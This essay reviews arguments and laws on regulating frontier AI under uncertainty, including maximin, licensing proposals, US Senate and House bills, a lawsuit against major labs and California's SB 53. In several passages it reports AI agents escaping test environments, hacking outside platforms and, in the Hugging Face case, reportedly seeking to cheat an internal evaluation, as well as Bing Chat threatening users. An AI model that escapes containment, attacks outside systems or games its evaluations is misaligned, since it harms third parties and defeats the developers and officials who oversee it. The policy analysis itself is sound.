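Suppose, using invented numbers, that licensing AI yields a future worth 40 if the technology turns out to be benign and 30 if it turns out to be dangerous, while leaving AI alone yields 100 or minus 1,000 respectively. A regulator using maximin compares the worst outcomes, 30 and minus 1,000, and chooses licensing. The choice would be the same if the 100 were a million, because maximin considers only the worst outcome of each option. A regulator who instead weighed each outcome by its probability would license AI only if the chance of danger were above about 5.5 per cent. Maximin is attractive when nobody knows that probability, but a regulator who uses it ignores how much good the technology might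 do.

Arbel and colleagues have several replies to people who stress the benefits lost by regulating AI. They write that many of these benefits also bring harms, such as growth that puts people out of work, and that regulation need not mean a ban. They also argue that human life is already very valuable and that people will go on innovating without super-capable AI. Future generations could speed up AI development if they judged it safe, but nobody can undo an extinction. If an asteroid or an exceptionally lethal pandemic threatened humanity, governments could relax the rules until the danger had passed.

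The last reply is the weakest, because a government can immediately lift a restriction on using an existing system but can't immediately obtain a system that nobody has built. Arbel and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that a small gain in readiness for uncertain threats cannot justify having no regulation. That is a reasonable argument for some regulation, but it doesn't justify any particular amount.

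Sunstein, whom they cite in support of maximin, is more guarded. In his 2020 article *Maximin*, he considers the rule a bad guide for most regulation. He allows that it may make sense when regulators cannot assign probabilities to terrible outcomes, but warns that a new technology may also offer some chance of extraordinary gains, which regulators should not simply ignore.

### Probabilities without data

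Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explained in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, why they reject estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier journeys, and astronomers can estimate the chance of a devastating asteroid impact from physics and what they know of asteroids' sizes and orbits. Human extinction caused by AI has no past cases and no agreed theory, so they think a forecaster's percentage is only a feeling expressed as a number.

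Arbel and colleagues report that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey gave a 10 per cent or higher chance of human extinction or severe disempowerment. They also warn against relying too heavily on any single survey, since the questions and methods differ. A strong objection to relying on these numbers is that respondents may know a great deal about building AI, but that does not make them good at forecasting an event that has never happened.

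The objection is much weaker against Sunstein's narrower principle, which is meant for cases where nobody can give a probability. Without the missing data, nobody can show that the risk is negligible either. Arbel and colleagues think there is enough theory and suggestive evidence to take the possibility of a large-scale calamity seriously, though they do not think one is likely.

Precaution needs less knowledge than Bommasani and colleagues would require, but it still takes some evidence, even if not a probability, to decide which imagined catastrophes to take seriously. Otherwise precaution would apply to every frightening story. There is now plenty of evidence for cyberattacks, because models have carried them out in tests and at least once without anyone telling them to. For an AI system that permanently disempowers humanity, people still have to rely much more on theory.

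Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, especially when the restriction is burdensome. They prefer policies that would be worth having even if the risk of catastrophe turned out to be negligible. But a company that releases a dangerous model also exposes people, without asking them, to a risk they might reasonably reject, so neither side can claim to leave everyone free to choose. Still, the argument is a good reason to try less burdensome precautions first.

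### Regulating AI as a technology

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024, was an early and influential application of this thinking to AI. In it, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 other researchers warned that companies were racing to build AI systems that could act on their own while spending far too little on safety. They wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable models and to halt development if worrying capabilities appeared. They also proposed rules that would take effect automatically when AI passed certain milestones and that governments could relax if progress slowed.

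This is close to the blueprint that Bommasani and colleagues published four months later. The main difference is that Bengio, Hinton and the others wanted governments to have the powers and expert staff in place before anyone found a dangerous capability, which deals with the worry raised in Transformer that the law might come too late.

Arbel and colleagues go further and would regulate AI as a technology, starting with its design. They disagree with an IBM representative who told Congress that it should regulate only particular applications, such as credit decisions or screening job applicants. A developer cannot guarantee that people will use a general-purpose model as intended, and officials cannot write a rule for every use. The Brookings researchers started from the same difficulty and asked for data on how people use AI. Arbel and colleagues conclude that the law should apply to the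 model itself, because this might prevent harms that no official had predicted.

Arbel and colleagues suggest that a firm might need a licence before it develops a new system or applies one in a new setting. Officials would review the system's architecture, objectives, training, testing and deployment, because a serious error could occur at any of these stages. They cite a training run in which OpenAI researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the objective, so that the model learned to produce whatever people liked least. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed only after it had finished. Arbel and colleagues say this should count as a major accident, but the model produced only offensive text and the mistake did no lasting damage. The case does show that a developer can lose track of what it is training.

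The proposal has a gap, because a licensing authority would need some way to tell a safe system from a dangerous one. Arbel and colleagues list things a firm might have to justify, including safety, accuracy, transparency and plans for a disaster. If nobody can measure safety well, officials might approve whatever comes with enough paperwork or refuse nearly everything. Licensing lets a government act before a system is released, but it does not help officials judge whether the system is safe.

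### "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, released the statement that John Cochrane later criticised. The announcement, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), names Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham as the organisers. The statement, only a few sentences long, says that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years. It lists large-scale job losses among the risks and much higher living standards among the opportunities.

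The signatories do not claim to know what will happen, and they treat that uncertainty as a reason to prepare. Cunningham said, "We are driving in the fog", though *Fortune* attributed the remark to Korinek. Korinek argued that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, that AI may allow only a few years, and that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". This argument requires only that institutions take longer to build than the disruption takes to arrive, so it applies even if the harm is reversible.

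*Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)* (DeLong, 2026) reprints an essay by the economics writer Noah Smith, who refused to sign because the statement names no action. Smith feared that the organisers might later publish specific policies and that people would assume he supported them. The statement's only hint of a policy was a call to "steer" AI towards complementing workers, an idea Smith associates with Daron Acemoglu, who helped revise the text and signed it. Smith thinks this kind of steering is close to impossible. James Watt could not have known in 1765 whether the steam engine would create more jobs than it destroyed, and Hinton wrongly predicted that AI would soon replace radiologists.

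Smith adds that US employment rates for people aged 20 to 24 and 25 to 54 are about the same as before ChatGPT, so doing nothing about the economy might be right. Brynjolfsson thinks the damage doesn't show in overall figures. Lichtenberg's *We are driving in the fog* (2026) reports that Brynjolfsson's dashboard, which uses payroll records for 4.6 million workers, shows employment shrinking by more than 4 per cent a year among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. But economists do not agree on which occupations are exposed. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures and found that they differ most on the jobs people usually consider at risk, such as telemarketing and tax preparation.

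Smith objects to the statement more than to precaution in general. He accepts that AI is "a very severe security threat" and that governments must act on it. Someone who follows Sunstein's narrower principle could agree, using precaution for possible catastrophes and waiting for better data on jobs, where a government can change course later. Brad DeLong, an economist at Berkeley, objected instead that "act now to understand" contradicts itself because thinking should come before action. But a government often has to act to learn, even if it only collects the payroll data.

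### Bills that would let the government block a model

Several proposals in the US Congress would put some version of this view into law, but Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026. They differ mainly in what the government would have to know before it could stop a developer.

The oldest proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing programme for the most advanced systems, and developers that did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, trained networks and training data on request, according to PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Otherwise,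 they could not deploy their systems. This ban would not require evidence of danger, but a developer could avoid it by taking part in the tests, whatever the results.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which had taken no action on it by June 2026. In September, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). They were now arguing more from evidence of harm than from a lack of evidence, and wrote that recent hacking by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger.

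A separate Senate draft would give the government a stronger power, allowing it to block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the terms, which Reuters obtained from people close to the talks between John Thune, the majority leader, Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. A company could challenge a decision to block its model in federal court. The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). That would move part of the burden of proof to the developer, but the government would still have to judge the model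 and perhaps defend its decision in court.

Outside groups wanted the Senate to go further. In a letter of 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other signatories asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. One reason they gave was that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight into what these models can do". Two weeks later the talks had stalled. Cruz said the committee could consider a bill only after the November election, as Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). The senators had not published a text when Reuters described the terms.

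In the House, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would include safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The sponsors are still seeking advice on the text of the bill.

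Other proposals rely on emergency powers too. Representative Ted Lieu's bill would require a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic has reportedly shown lawmakers a draft that would limit government action against advanced models to cases of imminent, catastrophic risk. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) quotes critics who say the draft would let technology firms decide how many deaths are acceptable.

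An emergency power is easier to defend than a licence because it leaves most models alone. But it is only partly precautionary. If officials must first show that a danger is immediate, they need much of the evidence that supporters of early action say they may not have. The power would be useful during an attack, when somebody could still stop it, but it would do little about a model whose danger nobody had noticed or one that people had already downloaded.

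The fate of all these bills depends on the new Congress that meets in January 2027, when unpassed bills lapse and their sponsors have to reintroduce them. Democrats won control in November and have stressed the need to regulate AI. In September, the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that Congress should "not smother American innovation". A Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, who promised to keep pushing it (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, 2026).

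### The lawsuit to halt frontier development

Rather than wait for Congress, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026, asking a judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California law against unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the groups call five practices unlawful, including developing artificial general intelligence and developing AI that improves itself.

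The groups call the models "black boxes" and argue that companies cannot protect the public from systems whose inner workings they do not understand. They also quote the companies' own leaders, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies equally to that estimate. But by giving it, Amodei showed that he takes the danger seriously, which makes it harder for Anthropic to tell a court that the danger is fanciful.

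The incidents in the complaint are better evidence than the percentages. The groups allege that hundreds of AI agents escaped from their test environments at OpenAI in July and hacked an outside platform, and that OpenAI did not find out until days later. They also cite unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. These incidents support a claim that the companies do not fully control their models, but the case for halting all frontier development would need much more support.

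As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled. The groups may have trouble with the law they chose, because private plaintiffs who sue under it must already have lost money or property, so they cannot rely on a future catastrophe alone.

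## The case for regulating in order to find out

Whether a government regulates AI early or waits for evidence, somebody has to produce the evidence for its later decisions. AI companies hold much of that evidence and have commercial reasons not to share it. Casper and colleagues therefore argue that the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce evidence.

"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" accepts that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason, though not always a decisive one, to postpone substantive regulation. It draws the opposite conclusion about process regulation, such as reporting duties, because the less a government knows about AI, the more it can learn from the reports.

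The argument works because a mistaken rule does less harm when it only requires information than when it bans something. Suppose a law covers every model that costs more than a set amount to develop. Cost is a poor guide to danger, which was one of Governor Newsom's complaints about SB 1047. If the law bans some uses of those models, a badly chosen threshold could keep a harmless product off the market. If the law only makes developers register the models, a few firms will register unnecessarily, a risk that Casper and colleagues call "practically negligible". Either law would miss a dangerous model that cost less than the threshold.

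### Why the existing evidence is skewed

Casper and colleagues think a government relying on the evidence it already has would systematically neglect some risks, partly because companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a chatbot for browsing the web that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the technical and organisational decisions behind it, so other developers could not learn from them.

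Some harms are easier to measure than others. Researchers can easily check whether a model makes hostile remarks about a group of people, and developers can train it not to. The same model may still associate that group with unflattering words and ideas, which is harder to spot. Standard tests don't necessarily help, because many tests meant to measure harmlessness mostly measure how capable a model is.

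A harm that has never happened leaves no record. The space shuttle Challenger's nine successful missions contributed to the neglect of safety warnings before it broke apart on its tenth, in 1986.

The people who do the research matter too. Most AI researchers are English-speaking men who work in a handful of countries. Their tests for bias, if designed around race and gender in the West, may miss caste discrimination in India. Many researchers also depend on the industry they study. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Another study that Casper and colleagues cite found that a large majority of academic computer scientists had at some point worked for large technology companies or received money from them.

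These biases can make AI look either safer or more dangerous than it is. A company may hide an embarrassing failure, but it may also exaggerate how powerful its model is to impress investors. The biases are a good reason to collect better evidence, but they don't show that the true risk is higher than the existing evidence suggests.

### The comparison with tobacco and oil

Casper and colleagues quote three calls for more evidence and ask readers to guess their sources. One is from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco. Another is from a 1990 paper by Fred Singer that argued against action on climate change. The third is from a 2024 letter in which Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed SB 1047. The three are hard to tell apart, and Casper and colleagues argue that industries have often asked for more research to delay regulation. They quote S. J. Green, a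 former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to regard a demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay".

According to the California report of June 2025, by Bommasani and colleagues, the tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but from 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed the uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a single line on each packet saying that smoking might be hazardous. The companies had lobbied against anything stronger, including a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on the packet. Similarly, ExxonMobil told the public that projections of global warming were speculative while its own researchers were making fairly accurate ones.

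Similar wording proves little, since someone who honestly wants evidence will sound much like a lobbyist who wants delay. The tobacco and oil companies concealed strong evidence of harm, whereas nobody has shown that an AI company is hiding proof of a coming catastrophe. Bommasani and colleagues say they are not attributing the same motives to AI firms.

So the tobacco precedent supports making companies disclose what they know, but gives much less support to acting without evidence. It also suggests that disclosure is not enough, because the tobacco companies kept confusing the public after the US Surgeon General linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that outsiders must be able to check what a company says.

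Casper and colleagues also criticize the September 2024 statement on evidence-based policy for not disclosing the business interests of five of its 17 authors. One was Meta's vice-president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies including Databricks, Together.ai and World Labs. In October 2024 the authors added in a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations and that the statement gave their personal views, but they did not name the companies.

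The complaint is fair, because readers of a political statement ought to know who might profit from it, but it doesn't refute the argument. The statement also supported incident reporting and a registry of models, which would have given some of those companies more duties. Casper and colleagues point out, though, that it gave regulators no particular role in either.

### Fifteen ways to produce evidence

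Casper and colleagues propose 15 objectives for regulation. The first is a national institute that researches risks and evaluates AI systems.

Nine more would require developers to document their models and practices. Developers would register frontier models with the government and describe each model's intended uses and basic features, such as its size. They would report their own risk assessments, commission independent ones and explain how they plan to reduce the risks. They would also report how they protect a model from theft, how much computing power they use, whether they have a procedure for shutting the model down and how people use it after release.

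Two objectives are meant to keep the documents from becoming a formality. Authorities would see them in full and the public would see an edited version, and courts could compare a defendant's documents with those of other developers. The last three objectives are labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and incident reports.

Casper and colleagues describe all 15 as process rules that do not assume any particular risk. That is true of most of them. The shutdown duty, for instance, would only require a developer to say whether it has a procedure, so a developer without one could comply by saying so. But a labelling rule changes the product itself, and if courts compare developers, the practices of the most careful firm could become a standard for the rest.

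The documents are supposed to change companies' behavior as well as inform the government. At present a company can be better off not writing a danger down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns businesses about engineers who email a supervisor about a design flaw, because the email may later help somebody sue. If every developer had to keep such records and outsiders read them, a firm with thin records would look worse than its competitors. But companies would still fear lawsuits, and their lawyers might make the records vague. The scheme therefore depends on readers who know enough to notice when a record is too vague.

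In February 2025, Casper and colleagues checked how many of the 15 objectives on their list each of seven jurisdictions had met. The totals are below.

| Jurisdiction | Met | Partly met or only proposed | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Brazil | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Canada | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| United States | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 14 |

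Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom had each fully met only the first objective, by setting up an AI institute. No jurisdiction let courts compare developers' documents in the way Casper and colleagues suggest, and only the EU required reports on what happens after a model's release.

The table is nearly two years old, and it overstated how much regulation was in place. It counts Brazil's bill as enacted when only the Senate had passed it, and it counts EU duties that had not yet taken effect. It also covers only national policy, so it would not have included the American state laws that followed.

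### How far the two sides have converged

Fei-Fei Li helped write the September 2024 statement and then helped lead the California report. The report nevertheless recommends much of what Casper and colleagues wanted. Its motto is "trust but verify". Developers know more about their models than anyone else, so the government should draw on their expertise, but it should also make sure others can test their claims.

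In the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Bommasani and colleagues scored 14 major developers on how much they made public and found that they disclosed little. The average score was 34 per cent for training data, 31 per cent for measures to reduce risk and only 15 per cent for the effects of a model after release.

Proponents recommend that developers publish more and that the law protect outside researchers. Companies' terms of service often forbid the tests that would reveal a model's flaws, and a researcher who runs them anyway risks a ban or a lawsuit. In 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates asked for a "safe harbor", meaning the kind of legal protection for good-faith testing that security researchers already have.

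Bommasani and colleagues also want a system for reporting harm from AI models after their release. They cite aviation, where NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, and vaccines, where health authorities collect reports of medical problems that follow vaccination. Such a system commits the government to very little, because officials can use the reports to warn people or decide that no new rule is needed.

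In July 2025 many of the researchers behind the September 2024 statement made similar proposals. They asked governments to encourage testing before release, monitor harm after it, require more disclosure of safety practices and protect outside researchers. They also favoured measures that would be useful even if AI did not increase a given risk, such as fixing insecure software. This time they warned that people have used calls for evidence to justify inaction, and they disclosed their commercial affiliations.

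The remaining disagreement is fairly small. Casper and colleagues would require developers to assess risks, while the others would sometimes only encourage it. Support has also come from the free-market side. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

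### What California's law has revealed so far

State Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored SB 1047, had introduced a milder bill, SB 53. In July 2025 he expanded it to follow the California report's recommendations, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed it that September.

The main duties apply to AI companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Each must publish a safety framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and how it protects its models from theft. Catastrophic risks are those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a California Assembly analysis. Smaller developers whose models exceed a computing threshold publish a simpler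 report.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The largest developers also send the office summaries of any catastrophic risk from the models they use internally, normally every three months, through a portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. These summaries matter because a model can do damage before its developer releases it. Each violation can cost up to $1 million.

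New York's RAISE Act and a law in Illinois take the same approach, combining published safety frameworks with incident reports.

The California law relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. According to a California Assembly analysis, the July 2025 draft included yearly outside audits of whether developers were following their own safety protocols, but the final law has no such audits. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by technology companies. Late amendments also narrowed the protection for whistleblowers, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

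The law faced its first big test in July 2026, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, reportedly to find information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation. The hack looks like exactly the kind of event a reporting law should catch, but the state said it did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

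The explanation is probably in the law's definitions. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), a law firm's guide, lists what counts as a critical incident. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the hack injured nobody. A model deceiving its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk also counts, even if nobody is injured, but the state evidently did not think this applied.

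People learned about the hack because OpenAI disclosed it. Wiener has said Newsom should have accepted the original bill. OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing.

The episode weakens the claim that process rules need no assumptions about risk. Legislators had to decide which events were worth reporting before they knew what would go wrong. They had deaths and injuries in mind, but the first serious incident was a break-in. Writing a reporting rule takes less understanding than writing a ban, but it still takes some. The mistake was easy to correct, however, because legislators can widen a definition without undoing anything that companies have built.

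The public knows almost nothing about the incidents that developers have reported. The reports are exempt from public records laws, to protect trade secrets and security. The Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing anonymised yearly summaries by 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Until then, outsiders can't judge whether the reports have taught officials anything.

The state has had to use other powers to learn more about the hack. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI for details of its models' security, as Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In November he sued the company, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026). A subpoena can obtain far more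 than a routine report, but an attorney general must know that something has happened before sending one.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by 13 researchers, defends SB 53 as a "critical first step" out of the evidence dilemma. It accepts that California needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Several of the researchers had worked on the California report.

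A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), addresses some of the same gaps. The bill dates from July, and Representative Lori Trahan's revisions of 19 November 2026 deal with reports of near misses, such as a hack that hurt nobody, and guaranteed access for evaluators, who would no longer depend on a developer's permission. The revisions also deal with corrective orders, which go beyond gathering information and require a company to change what it is doing, so the bill would combine process regulation with some substantive regulation.

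### Whether reporting costs too much

The most common objection to process rules is that they create too much paperwork for developers. Casper and colleagues reply that documentation costs companies far less than restrictions on what they may build, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most burdensome tasks these rules would require, such as assessing risks. Bommasani and colleagues add that companies already produce much of the required information for their own use.

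Both replies are convincing for the largest companies but weaker for a start-up that has made no such promises. This is a good reason to limit the heaviest duties to big developers, as SB 53 does.

Costs rise quickly once a law requires safety measures as well as reports. OpenAI said that tightening security around the training and testing of its models had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes an expert who suspects that the stricter rules OpenAI requested would also help the company by hindering competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, but it applies much less to a duty to report a break-in than to the monitoring and security duties that OpenAI asked for.

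The First Amendment also limits disclosure rules in the United States, because it restricts the government's power to make people speak. Bommasani and colleagues note that courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure rule if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial". The date and nature of an incident would presumably qualify, but a company's estimate of the chance that its model will cause a catastrophe might not, since experts disagree widely about such estimates.

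### Whether reporting leads to heavier rules

Some opponents worry mainly about what governments will do with the reports. Casper and colleagues admit that reports can lead to further regulation and lawsuits, which can hurt companies. But they argue that if this happens, it will be because people found the information persuasive, and that a democratic society should not need protection from information about the products it uses.

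California looks like an early example. In November 2026, about 14 months after signing SB 53, Newsom published recommendations for much stronger rules. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises them. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

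Anyone who predicted in 2025 that a disclosure law would lead to restrictions was arguably right about the direction of policy, but it is less clear that the disclosure law was the cause. The governor's office cites dozens of incidents in which AI models escaped from test environments and attacked outside platforms, and the best-known of these fell outside SB 53's reporting rules. California might well have proposed the same restrictions without SB 53.

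The reply from Casper and colleagues also assumes that the information will be good enough to persuade people of something true. Incidents may double only because use has doubled, so a count of them can mislead if nobody knows how many people were using the models. The company that looks hardest for problems may also report the most, and so appear the most dangerous.

### Whether anyone can compare and use the reports

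SB 53 does little to make reports comparable. According to the California Assembly analysis, the law sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. If one company reported the results of a test for hacking ability and another described a different test or gave no figures, an official could not tell from their reports which model was more dangerous.

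The obvious remedy is to standardise how companies measure and report harm, with one definition of an incident, one scale of severity and one measure of how widely people use a model. But the standard could be a bad one. SB 53 already had a common definition of a critical incident, and it left out the Hugging Face hack. A sensible compromise would standardise basic facts, such as what happened, when and to whom, and leave room to report anything the form doesn't cover.

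Someone also has to revise the standard. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that under SB 53 an agency can recommend changes to key definitions each year, but the legislature has to adopt them. That may work in California, where legislators pass hundreds of bills a year. Congress is much slower, and ARI would let federal agencies set standards themselves.

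Even comparable reports are useless if nobody in government can interpret them. The office that receives California's reports is an emergency agency, and judging whether a developer has tested a model properly takes a different kind of expertise. This is presumably why Casper and colleagues put a national AI institute at the top of their list. California has started to build up some expertise. One of the researchers behind the Carnegie report, Michael Chen, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services. (Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has joined Anthropic, which shows how hard it is for governments to compete for such people.)

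The state also plans to rely on outsiders. Newsom recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Another California Assembly analysis calls the organisations under SB 813 "super-auditors" that could judge whether a system does better than the legal minimum. Technology trade associations opposed SB 813.

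Bommasani and colleagues also propose publishing more, so that journalists, academics and campaigners can do some of the analysis. In response to critics who fear "transparency washing", where companies disclose a great deal and nothing improves, they ask governments to plan in advance how they will act on what they learn. But California keeps its most revealing reports confidential. It has good reasons, since companies may be franker in private and a detailed account of a security flaw could help attackers. As a result, a handful of officials have to understand the reports without much help.

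## The case for rules that need no full description of the technology

Some rules might work even if nobody in government can interpret a developer's reports, because officials could apply them without knowing much about the model. A government can punish people for what they do with AI, make developers pay for the damage their models cause, require developers to manage their own risks, or strengthen what people might use AI to attack. None of these approaches requires a list of everything AI systems can do. They still require some knowledge, but the person who needs it may be a judge or someone at a company or in a hospital's IT department instead of a regulator.

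### Laws on uses and outcomes

Chisholm writes that "fraud is fraud, with or without AI" in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, an October 2026 article for the Foundation for Economic Education, which favours free markets. Likewise, lenders may not discriminate, whether a clerk or an algorithm chooses the borrowers, and competitors may not fix prices, whether they agree in person or use software.

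In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada negligent because its chatbot had invented a refund policy. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. The tribunal only had to know what the chatbot told the customer and what the airline's actual policy was, so it could decide the case without finding out why the model made the policy up.

Chisholm would accept a new rule before anyone is hurt if lawmakers identified a specific danger, explained why existing law could not deal with it and kept the rule narrow. That leaves more room for precaution than his title suggests. Someone worried about biological weapons, for example, can name the danger and point out that punishing the attacker afterwards would be a poor remedy.

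Legislators can also write new rules for particular uses, as Stanovsky and colleagues' two tiers would do. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* explains why this may work better than regulating the model. The same model can write children's stories that are unsuitable for children, legal documents that contain invented facts, and code that has security holes. A single rule for all three uses would be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance", because it could refer only to what they have in common, such as the model's size, which is a poor guide to any of these harms.

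Officials can write a rule for a use only if they know the use exists. Howell (2024), in *The AI ecosystem is complex and dynamic*, complains that European and American rules manage only risks somebody has already identified or anticipated. HealthExec's *4 points crucial to the nimble regulation of GenAI* reports that Howell still prefers rules for specific uses to generic ones, and accepts that "some harm is inevitable as society learns". Accepting this is reasonable if the first harms are small enough to learn from.

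Officials also have to be able to see the harm. A customer who loses money to a scam usually finds out, but a job applicant may never learn that a model marked her down. Other harms build up across many products. Leicht's *AI Is Not A Product* gives the example of smartphones. If they have damaged teenagers' mental health, the cause was their spread through society, and no decision about a single phone or app would have prevented the damage.

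A government could require an outcome, such as "your system must not mislead customers", and let the firm decide how to achieve it. But regulators usually publish guidance on how to comply, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that this softens the rule. Enforcement policies often state or imply that a firm that followed the guidance only has to correct the problem going forward. In practice, the firm's duty is then something like "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but well short of a guarantee. Writing the guidance also takes some of the technical knowledge that the outcome rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

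### Liability

If developers must pay for the damage their models do, they have a reason to look for dangers that no official has thought of. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, see this as the main advantage of liability. Officials don't have to predict whether harm will come from a model's data, design, training or hardware. A court examines the harm after it has happened, when much more is known.

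The court still has to know quite a lot. In most cases the victim must prove that the developer was negligent, and American judges often explain negligence by comparing the cost of a precaution with the loss it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that loss. If a safeguard costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $500 million, a developer that skips it is negligent if the chance of the loss was above 0.2 per cent. For a new kind of AI accident, nobody may know whether the chance was 0.02 per cent or 2 per cent, which makes it hard for a court to judge negligence, much as it makes it hard for a legislature to write rules.

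Strict liability avoids this problem because the developer must pay no matter how careful it was. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes strict liability as a workaround that tort law (the law of compensation for injuries) developed for complicated technology. But the victim normally still has to prove that the product caused the harm. If a criminal uses a persuasive email to empty someone's bank account, the victim would have to find out whether an AI model wrote the email and, if so, which one.

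A developer can also argue that a user who tricked a model into ignoring its safeguards broke the chain of causation between the developer and the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) would allow this defence only when the trick was sophisticated, since otherwise a developer could install weak safeguards and then blame whoever got past them. That seems right, but a court would need expert help to decide which tricks are sophisticated.

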